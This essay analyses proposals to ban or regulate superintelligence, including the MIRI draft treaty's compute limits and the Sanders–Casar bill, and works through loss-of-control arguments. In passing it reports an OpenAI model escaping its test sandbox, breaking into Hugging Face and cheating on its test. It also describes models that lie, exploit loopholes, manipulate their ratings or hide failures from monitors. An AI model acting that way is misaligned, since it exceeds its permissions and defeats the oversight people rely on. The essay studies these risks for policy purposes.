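Amodei compares the system to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. The comparison supports independent testing, but it makes the final decision sound easier than it would be. An aviation regulator can compare an aircraft with decades of accident records, while an AI regulator would have to decide whether a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which is highly capable at hacking but has safeguards that usually hold, poses an unacceptable risk. Amodei's essay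 does not define an unacceptable level of risk. A capability test can inform the decision, but someone still has to judge how much risk is tolerable, much as with a risk threshold.

Once a good automated test exists, running it on one more model is cheap. Building the range took five months, but the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost only about $2,000 in computation at the median price. A law could therefore set a fairly low compute threshold for automated tests, so that more models are tested, and reserve lengthy expert reviews for the models that do well.

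Better capability tests cannot catch dangerous models that the compute threshold fails to select for testing. If a compute threshold selects 80% of dangerous models and the tests identify 90% of those, the system catches only 72% of them. Regulators would therefore still need a power like the European Commission's to designate models below the threshold.

A larger gap in the proposal is that it would let the government block deployment, but some risks arise before release. Automated research takes place inside the company, and Anthropic's own policy says that, in the near term, sabotage by a misaligned system is most likely to be a concern where AI companies use their own models extensively. For these two of the four risks, a check at release could come too late. The draft SAFE AI Act fits them better because it also covers internal use.

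Amodei presents his proposal as suited to the current stage of AI. He thinks the most powerful systems may become more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" than aircraft, perhaps relatively soon, and that governments may then need more aggressive measures.

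## Why do some argue that only a global ban would be safe?

Some researchers and campaigners think governments already need far more aggressive measures than testing and licensing. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI, humans will lose control of it by default.

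In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause on large training runs. Yudkowsky (2023) replied in a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that six months would not come close to solving the problem. He wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He and Soares made the full case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and a team at MIRI published a draft treaty that November.

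Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued for a similar prohibition in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026 and in TIME that September.

### The argument

These writers share an argument with five premises:

1. Humans would probably lose control of a superintelligence that developers made with present methods. Yudkowsky's TIME article calls the death of everyone on Earth the most likely result, in a passage that BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023) quotes.
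2. No available test can show beforehand that such a system is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement on their book's website.
3. Nobody knows how capable an AI must be before it becomes dangerous, so a developer that obeys every regulation may still cross the line. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares this to driving towards a cliff in fog.
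4. One failure may be irreversible. After a failure with superhuman AI, Yudkowsky writes, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead".
5. A halt in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to carry on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

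Proponents of a global ban conclude that development has to stop everywhere. In his Persuasion article *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) calls an international prohibition "the only solution". In his TIME article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) adds that governments should not wait for another warning shot.

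The argument also depends on how people use the time a halt would provide. Yudkowsky guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least about thirty years, half the sixty-odd years researchers took to reach the AI of 2023. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty describes the halt as breathing room for this research. If the research failed, ending the halt would bring back the original danger. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the research to make progress. Adler, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that they consider the problem possible to solve, but very hard without repeated attempts.

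### The October 2025 statement

A much broader group has endorsed a weaker demand. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support. According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

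Someone can sign the statement without believing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. A person who put the risk at 2% might still want scientists to agree on a safe method first. MIRI's treaty is conditional too, since it would last only until developers could proceed safely. But it would also stop large training runs and some research well short of superintelligence, whereas the statement sets no limit below superintelligence. The statement is stricter in one respect, because it would keep even a safe superintelligence illegal until the public wanted one.

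Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it. He concludes, as the Marketing AI Institute reports, that a prohibition would lead governments to create an official body to build it, giving them sole control of the most powerful technology ever made. His objection is serious if safety can be proved only by building and testing the system. Yudkowsky and Soares think a good enough theory could replace such a test, because engineers have sometimes sent space probes into conditions they could not reproduce on Earth and succeeded the first time. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are incapable of harming people. The prohibition would become permanent if neither approach worked.

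### Would humans lose control?

In their book, quoted in a Lawfare review, Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them. The training algorithm finds billions of parameters that produce good scores, but nobody can reliably read a goal in those numbers or write one into them. High scores show how a model behaves in training, but not why. For example, a model that pursues its users' interests and a model that pursues high ratings may give identical answers while people do the rating. Their behavior would differ if the second model found a way to control the ratings directly.

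Scher and colleagues describe two ways this could lead to human extinction. An AI far more capable than humans might kill them to stop them from building a rival. Or it might pursue a goal that leaves no room for human survival, much as a construction project can destroy an anthill. Scher and colleagues cite easier problems that remain unsolved as evidence that developers are not on course to prevent this. Current models still exploit loopholes in their tasks, lie to users, and can be tricked into giving forbidden answers.

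These failures show that developers have imperfect control over present models, but not what a superintelligence would do. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that the book makes an extraordinary claim and supports it with thought experiments instead of the extraordinary evidence it needs. This is a fair objection to near-certainty, but a much weaker one to a claim that the risk is, say, 10%.

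Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, denies that any such danger exists. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti published in Persuasion, he argues that computers have no goals beyond their instructions. His example is an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in July 2026. OpenAI had turned off the model's safeguards and told it to attempt advanced hacking. The model got onto the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and used what it found there to cheat on the test. It then finished the assignment and reported its results, which Kaplan takes as proof that it had no aims of its own.

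But nobody had told the model to break into another company. The argument for a ban applies even to an AI that pursues a goal people assigned it, since the AI is dangerous enough if it uses means nobody approved. Kaplan would call that behavior a bug, which people can fix if they can switch the program off. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a program that people can't switch off.

In *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, blames this year's rogue-agent incidents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test AI. Better sandboxes would probably have prevented some of them. But a sandbox for superintelligence would need to have no leak that an attacker much cleverer than its designers could find.

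LeCun also thinks the risk depends on how developers build AI. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he considers today's language models uncontrollable but too weak to be a threat, and expects more capable AI to come from other designs. This is compatible with the first premise, which concerns only present methods. If a safer design worked, governments could permit it and forbid the dangerous ones, so a ban on all superintelligence would be broader than necessary. But governments would still need to stop companies from using the dangerous designs, especially if those were cheaper or reached high capability sooner.

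A more hopeful possibility is that alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, will improve alongside capability. Developers could use each trustworthy model to help train and monitor a slightly more capable one, but mistakes might accumulate. If each step preserved the intended goals 98% of the time and nobody corrected the failures, the chance of twenty successful steps in a row would be only 67%. Developers would catch some failures, which could greatly improve the odds unless the models had learned to hide them.

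*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that understanding an AI well enough to direct it also reveals how to make it more capable. If so, alignment research may never catch up with capabilities. Nobody has measured whether such research advances alignment or capabilities more, so the "probably" in the first premise is a matter of judgement, on which informed people differ enormously.

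### Can anyone test for safety in advance?

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into the time before an AI could kill everyone if it tried and the time after. All testing happens in the first period, but its results have to hold in the second. They compare this to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country. The townspeople can still refuse him the job, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

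Testers could instead trick an AI into thinking it could take over. But an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one that would see through it, so the test still leaves out the systems that matter most. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, which is more optimistic overall, calls a version of this the King Lear problem, after the king who judged his daughters by how they behaved while he held power and then gave it to them.

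Even a perfectly realistic test has statistical limits. Suppose testers give a model 10,000 chances to misbehave and it never does. They can be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehaviour is below about 3 in 10,000. A model with a rate just under that limit would misbehave nearly 300 times in a million chances in real use. That may be acceptable for rude answers, but not if one act of misbehaviour could be fatal to everyone.

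Critics doubt that the change from AI that could not take over to AI that could would be so sharp. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* raises the possibility that the situation would no longer be significantly new by the time AI could confidently take over. If capability grew in small steps, testers could learn at each one, and the last step would be no larger than the earlier ones.

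Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an example from the history of physics. Newton's mechanics makes very accurate predictions in a wide range of cases, but it fails at speeds near that of light. Before Einstein, the only clues were small anomalies such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. The example shows that a long record of success doesn't guarantee success in new conditions. Failure may still be unlikely, and engineers often extrapolate safely by small amounts.

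This premise is still the most secure of the five, because it is only the claim that no *available* test can show that a superintelligence is safe. Even for today's models, a reassuring test result is weaker evidence than an alarming one.

### Would there be a warning?

LeCun's main objection is that people make technology safe by using it and fixing what goes wrong. He has written that worrying about superhuman AI now is like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. In *Yann LeCun*, a TIME interview, he says that nobody in 1960 would have put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it. Airliners took decades of careful engineering to become safe, and he expects AI to follow the same course. He accepts that mistakes may hurt some people but says they will not wipe out humanity.

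The comparison with jet engines works only if humanity can survive the early failures. After a plane crash, investigators recover the wreckage, engineers fix the fault and other planes keep flying. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI developers will learn from small failures, but they deny that those lessons will be enough for the first system that could overpower everyone. Experience with jet engines can't settle this because it never involved a machine that could resist being repaired.

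LeCun thinks such a system will not appear suddenly. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI improves gradually across many fields and that, with proper safety standards, developing it is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also said that today's AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. Those exceptions matter because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. If AI can automate that research, progress may stop being gradual. Scher and colleagues think this automation could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, and they cite independent experts who, in 2025, gave median dates for the automation between 2028 and 2033.

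Kaplan replies that self-improvement always reaches a limit. A programmer might cut a browser's loading time from ten seconds to one and then to a tenth of a second, but can never make a page arrive before the user requests it. But the browser still becomes a hundred times faster on the way to its limit, and the example gives no reason to think that the limit for AI is near human ability.

Others think superintelligence is too remote to guide policy. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls it a science-fiction term (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). If he is right that it is far off, governments have more time to prepare and less reason to halt large training runs now. But the first failure would be no easier to survive if it came later. The October 2025 statement would also do little harm in that case, because it prohibits only something that nobody could build yet.

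People also disagree about whether companies would heed a warning. According to Verdict, LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it". *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, a commentary on one of his online debates, distinguishes the claim that "we will see the threat and stop" from the claim that "there is no threat". The first is close to what supporters of a pause believe, provided that somebody measures the danger and has the power to stop development.

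The precautions OpenAI took over its Astra model in August 2026 support both sides. Testing gave a usable warning, but only after the company had built the model, and before it knew whether the model had crossed the capability threshold. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a later Financial Times report that OpenAI dismantled the team that made such assessments. It is also easier to test for hacking ability than to detect an AI that is waiting for a better opportunity to escape control.

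Kaplan sees the same uncertainty as a reason not to ban superintelligence. If no clear line separates it from ordinary AI, he argues, a government cannot ban it without stopping all related research and withdrawing the most advanced models too. Scher and colleagues accept much of this. Their treaty would set its compute limit below the largest existing models because nobody knows where the danger begins. That uncertainty is a good reason to set a low limit, but a limit far below the point of danger would also block a lot of safe development.

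### Would one country's halt achieve anything?

A halt by the United States alone might gain six months for safety research that Yudkowsky thinks could take thirty years. An agreement between the United States and China would gain more time, but Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up within a couple of years unless the two countries also enforced the halt elsewhere. A commentary from the defence think tank RUSI therefore proposes that Britain ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition for a worldwide ban.

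A halt in one country, like restraint by one company, might still do some good if others followed. It might also delay the leading companies at a crucial moment. But the competition that weakens a halt in one country also makes a worldwide ban difficult, because each government has to trust that its rivals have stopped.

### What a ban can and cannot guarantee

Supporters of a ban often set a very high standard for AI safety. UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* argues that nobody today can guarantee that superintelligence would remain controllable. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* calls for a global pause on new frontier models, partly because every solution to alignment would be only probabilistic. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agrees that solutions can only be probabilistic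 but thinks they may still be better than nothing.

A ban cannot guarantee safety either, if a guarantee means no chance of disaster. It would rule out superintelligence only while everyone obeyed it, and a secret project might break it or a new government might withdraw. Miotti himself warns that within a few years, better algorithms and chips could reduce the resources needed for superintelligence so much that monitoring becomes impossible. Scher calls the plan to verify a halt in AI research one of the treaty's weak points. Yudkowsky wrote only that his own proposal would bring "a chance" that a child named Nina might live.

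A ban can also end badly. If it collapsed after ten years, developers might have better chips, a backlog of new ideas and a strong reason to hurry, while safety research might have made little progress. Or governments might use the ban to keep the technology for themselves, as Ball fears. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* that states already ban dangerous technologies, such as chemical weapons, without becoming totalitarian. This answers the fear that a ban would create a police state, but it doesn't address the risk that a government would secretly break the ban.

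Nothing can guarantee safety, so the claim that only a ban can do so is false. The claim that a ban would lower the risk *most* is more modest and could be true. Its supporters have to show that a realistic ban, even allowing for the ways it could fail, would leave less danger than any alternative. One alternative is a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would move slowly and openly towards superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend that the United States and China agree to one.

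### How likely does disaster have to be?

Under the version of the argument that requires a guarantee of safety, any risk above zero, even one in a billion, is enough to rule out regulated development. This standard is a poor guide to policy because it would also rule out the ban.

For the claim about lowering risk, the required probability depends on how well the ban works. Let p be the chance of disaster if development continues under regulation, and f the chance that a ban fails before anyone has made superintelligence safe. Let k be how many times as dangerous development would then be, compared with never having had a ban. Finally, let w be the chance that the ban itself causes an equally bad disaster, for instance through a war over enforcement. The risk with a ban is then roughly

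f × k × p + w

This is smaller than p only if f × k is below 1 and p is greater than w / (1 − f × k). In the table, w is set at 2%. The last column compares the ban with a slowdown that halves the risk and causes no disasters of its own. All these numbers are hypothetical.

| How the ban performs | Safer than regulated development if p is above | Safer than the slowdown if p is above |
|---|---|---|
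| 30% chance of failure, no extra danger afterwards | 2.9% | 10% |
| 50% chance of failure, 1.5 times the danger afterwards | 8% | Never |
| 70% chance of failure, 1.5 times the danger afterwards | Never | Never |

A fairly reliable ban can therefore be the safest option even if disaster is unlikely, while a fragile one is never the safest option, however likely disaster is. These figures cover only the danger, so the required probability is higher for anyone who also counts the benefits lost under a ban.

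Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. That year, Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%, though he favours pacing AI development over banning it. LeCun, by contrast, has "zero concerns" about extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

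Yudkowsky's proposal requires a higher probability of doom to justify it than most other proposals do, because he wants governments to accept some risk of nuclear war to stop a forbidden training run. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that this makes sense for someone who thinks doom is more than 99% likely, but is "absolutely insane" below 20%. In the first row of the table, raising w from 2% to 15% would raise the required p from 2.9% to about 21%. However, a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. A person who considers extinction ten times worse could therefore count that 15% as 1.5%, which would lower the required p to about 2%.

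In the LessWrong discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one participant put the risk from AI at about 1% and said almost everyone would reject Yudkowsky's plan at 1% but accept it at 50%. Another replied that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, which would justify several decades of safety research. Both can be right, because a 1% risk can justify decades of research without justifying a policy that might start a war.

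A risk of disaster high enough to convince governments that a ban is worthwhile may not be high enough to make them keep it. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless state might build superintelligence if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They still expect states to comply, because they think disaster is far more likely than 5% and that leaders who understood this would hold back because they don't want to die either.

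## What would a ban forbid, and where would the line be?

A treaty that said only "do not build superintelligence" would be nearly impossible to apply, because every developer could argue that its next model falls short of superintelligence. Drafters have tried to avoid this problem in two ways. The draft treaty that MIRI's researchers published in November 2025 mainly limits the computation, chips and new methods that go into a model, while the bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar unveiled in September 2026 mainly describes what the forbidden system could do.

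### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China and open to every other country. Those two governments would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. A technical body under the council would run the agreement from day to day.

The first article forbids members to develop superintelligence or carry out activities that "materially advance toward" it. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. To prove a violation, an inspector only has to show that the training run was too large.

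The limits on training are as follows:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval beforehand, and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of older models | Prohibited |

A model with a billion parameters and 1.6 trillion training tokens would stay just below the first line, at 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP. One with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and need approval. Its developer would have to give the technical body an estimate of the compute and supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, so either country could block a mid-sized training run in the other. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version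 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was more lenient. It treated 30 days of silence from the agency as approval, unless the agency gave notice that it needed longer.

The separate limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. Many of their parameters are public, so a treaty could not take them back, but it could stop people from improving the models very much. The limit is tight by current standards. If post-training took 20% of the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP behind DeepSeek-R1, it used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times what the draft would allow. A developer might try to get around the limit by splitting post-training into many small runs on the same model. The articles that define and limit training runs do not specify whether the compute from successive runs is counted together, so a final treaty would have to settle this.

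The draft would also keep developers from lowering their official count by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but which chips can process faster. It counts operations in 16-bit equivalents or in the format the developer used, whichever gives the higher total.

### Why 16 chips?

Members would have to keep every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. They would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Two servers with eight H100s each would be just within the limit, and adding a third in the same building would exceed it. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

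Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would notice the rule. The number also fits the training limits. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s perform

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s

At that rate, an unregistered cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 FLOP in about five years. It could therefore complete a small training run, but a prohibited run would take so long that the model would probably be obsolete by the time it was finished.

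Scher and colleagues make less reassuring assumptions. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, they calculate that 16 chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A patient government might wait that long. Ten sets of 16 chips in separate buildings could finish a 10^24 run in about ten weeks if their owners found an efficient way to train across slow connections. This would be illegal, because the draft would treat chips networked for a joint task as one cluster, but it would also be hard to detect. The 16-chip limit is already twice what Yudkowsky and Soares's book called clearly safe, and Scher and colleagues say it might have to come down to eight.

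### Where 10^24 falls among existing models

The prohibition would start well below the models that people use now.

| Model | Training compute | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with public parameters | about 5 × 10^24 | 5 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6 |
| GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 |
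| Largest runs of 2025 | probably over 10^26 | over 100 |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. They set their limit below some existing models because they expect methods to improve before any treaty takes effect and want a margin for error. As a precedent, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships.

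Unlike navies that gave up ships, companies would not have to scrap anything under the draft and could keep running the models they had already trained. But the navies knew what they were losing, whereas a low compute limit would also stop an unknown number of future models that would have been harmless.

### Why the draft restricts research

Better training methods would soon make a limit on compute useless. Scher and colleagues assume that training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train when the treaty begins would take only 10^22 FLOP about four years later, and anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in 18 days without telling the authorities.

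How long the limits last depends on how far the treaty can slow this down:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until a 10^24 FLOP model needs only 10^22 |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 1.9-fold, Patel and Han's measurement on small models | 7.2 |
| 1.2-fold | 25 |

If safety research took thirty years, as Yudkowsky guessed it might, progress in methods would have to stay below about 17% a year for the original limits to last. The coalition could lower the limits as methods improved, but would then have to find and monitor clusters smaller than 16 chips, and eventually ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

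Steady progress is also easier to handle than a sudden breakthrough, because governments can anticipate it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. An invention of that size would use up almost two years of the treaty's margin at once. A different approach to AI might need so few chips that limits on compute would hardly affect it.

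The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- ways to train a model across many scattered sites, or to evade the compute limits
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The last two matter because a data centre with more efficient chips is smaller, draws less power and is easier to hide, even though neither reduces the number of operations a model needs. The technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled or banned. Members would have to monitor controlled research and could not fund, teach or publish banned research.

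Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal, and the draft encourages it. But a method developed for one field can also work in another. Suppose a team that designs drugs finds a way to train its model on a tenth of the data. If the method also works for language models, the team has accidentally made a banned discovery. The draft expects this to happen and requires each country to set up a secure channel for reporting and containing such discoveries. The scientists would then have to keep the result secret, even though it might be the best of their careers.

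A ban on AI methods would have some precedent in American law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. But the courts never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on AI methods would affect many more people, since knowledge of them is already widespread and most of it has nothing to do with weapons.

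Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea and that they are not excited about them, but their reasoning is hard to fault if one accepts their premises. Without limits on research, a compute limit can't be expected to last for decades. Anyone who finds the research limits intolerable should therefore see a compute ban as a way to gain several years.

### What would stay legal

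People could keep using existing chatbots and other AI services. Companies could build products on them, train small models freely and train medium-sized ones with approval. The technical body could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe, even above 10^24 FLOP, unless the United States or China objected.

This leniency towards existing models made more sense in 2025, when Scher and colleagues wrote that running existing AIs did not obviously help anyone build superintelligence. They say governments would also have to control the use of any model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, or that could do much of the work of AI research, and that this would take much more invasive monitoring. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates Critical for cyberattacks. The draft's training limits would stop OpenAI from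 making a successor but would leave Astra in use. A treaty signed now would need a clause on existing dangerous models, and that clause could not rely on training compute.

The restrictions have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest governments might lift them once alignment researchers have a record of success over many years, experts agree that the researchers' methods work for superintelligence, and a single, globally monitored project is ready to proceed cautiously.

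### Who could change the numbers

The draft calls its figures guesses, so the procedure for revising them matters almost as much as the figures. The head of the technical body could immediately change a compute limit, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and each council member would have a veto.

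In the earlier version, a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members could change the limits by majority vote. The new version is probably more acceptable to Washington and Beijing, since neither would let other countries outvote it on its most important technology. But it makes the limits hard to tighten. If the two governments disagree, the limits stay the same and allow more capable AI each year as methods improve. It would be better for the limits to fall on a fixed schedule unless both governments agreed to stop the reductions.

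### Why other proposals allow a thousand times more

The idea of a worldwide compute limit is older than the MIRI draft. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban on developing AI with more than an agreed amount of compute, and an agency to enforce it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the limits in later proposals. Their figures for the MIRI draft match its text, and the table uses their figures for the other proposals.

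| Proposal (2025) | Run prohibited above | Licence or monitoring above | Speed prohibited above | Speed regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, *Building the Pause Button* | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

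The proposed limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Nobody has found the amount of compute at which AI becomes dangerous, so the limits depend on how each proposal is meant to affect today's AI. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would end the training of models like those now at the frontier. A limit of 10^27 would leave the 2025 frontier legal and stop developers somewhat beyond it. If the largest training runs passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and grew fourfold a year, they would reach 10^27 in less than two years.

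The licensing rules also close part of the gap. Under Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals, a developer would need a licence from 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator could still refuse a dangerous run well below the absolute limit. Scher and colleagues would leave regulators much less to decide, because they think regulators know no better than developers how to make an advanced AI safe.

Limits on computing speed can matter more than limits on total compute. Miotti's limit of 10^19 FLOP/s is about the speed of 10,000 H100s. If that limit applies to each cluster, a 10^27 FLOP training run at 40% utilization would take about eight years. Under Aguirre's limit, which is ten times higher, the same run would take less than ten months.

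All of these limits weaken as training becomes more efficient. At threefold yearly gains, efficiency improves a thousandfold in a little over six years. A 10^24 FLOP limit would then permit models that take 10^27 FLOP to train today, and a 10^27 limit would permit models that would now take 10^30, far more than anyone has ever used. A 10^27 limit is therefore too high for anyone who thinks the danger lies just past today's models, unless the treaty also limits research. A lower limit leaves more room for error, but governments would have to track much smaller clusters.

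### The Sanders–Casar bill

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict this before training. Sanders and Casar nonetheless try to set such a limit in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and unveiled on 23 September.

The bill's definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, defined it as AI that shows, or could easily be modified to show, capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. The bill they unveiled covers a system that *beats* human cognitive performance in *most* domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both versions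 also cover a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which in the summary includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on "advanced" AI. Stan reports that the pause would use a compute threshold, covering systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, which is the EU's threshold and ten times MIRI's limit. During the pause, a developer could still train a model with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, which the MIRI draft would forbid.

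The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. A future president could prolong the pause simply by leaving the department short of staff.

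Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the government dissolves the firm. By contrast, Senator Hawley's 2025 bill on testing advanced AI (text on congress.wiki) would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

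The bill would bind only people under American law, so its sponsors also want a wider ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says the bill would direct the United States to seek agreements that stop superintelligence worldwide. The summary lists export controls among the means. The domestic ban and pause would not depend on other countries agreeing.

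### Would it ban AI that already exists?

The early September wording quite possibly covers some existing models. The best models of 2026 already perform a broad range of tasks at least as well as most adults, including writing, translating, programming and answering examination questions. The word "match" sets the bar at human level, usually called artificial general intelligence, rather than at superintelligence. The phrase about easy modification lowers the bar further, because a model might reach human level once someone gives it better tools or a little more training. If an existing model did qualify, the consequences would be drastic, since under the summary the new agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligence.

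The later wording is narrower, but it doesn't specify which humans or which tasks to use for the comparison, so whoever chooses them decides what the law prohibits. For example, a model might beat the average adult on 85 of 100 tasks, the typical professional on 55 and the world's best specialist on 10. It then beats humans at most tasks by the first two standards but not by the third. If officials add 20 tasks that the model cannot do, it beats professionals on only 55 of 120, or 46%, and becomes legal again under the professional standard, although the model hasn't changed.

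The bill's "precursor characteristics" raise the same problem more sharply. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban AI that displays them, and lists them as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. Officials could use warning signs to decide where to look, but a ban on every system able to deceive people would cover AI that companies already have.

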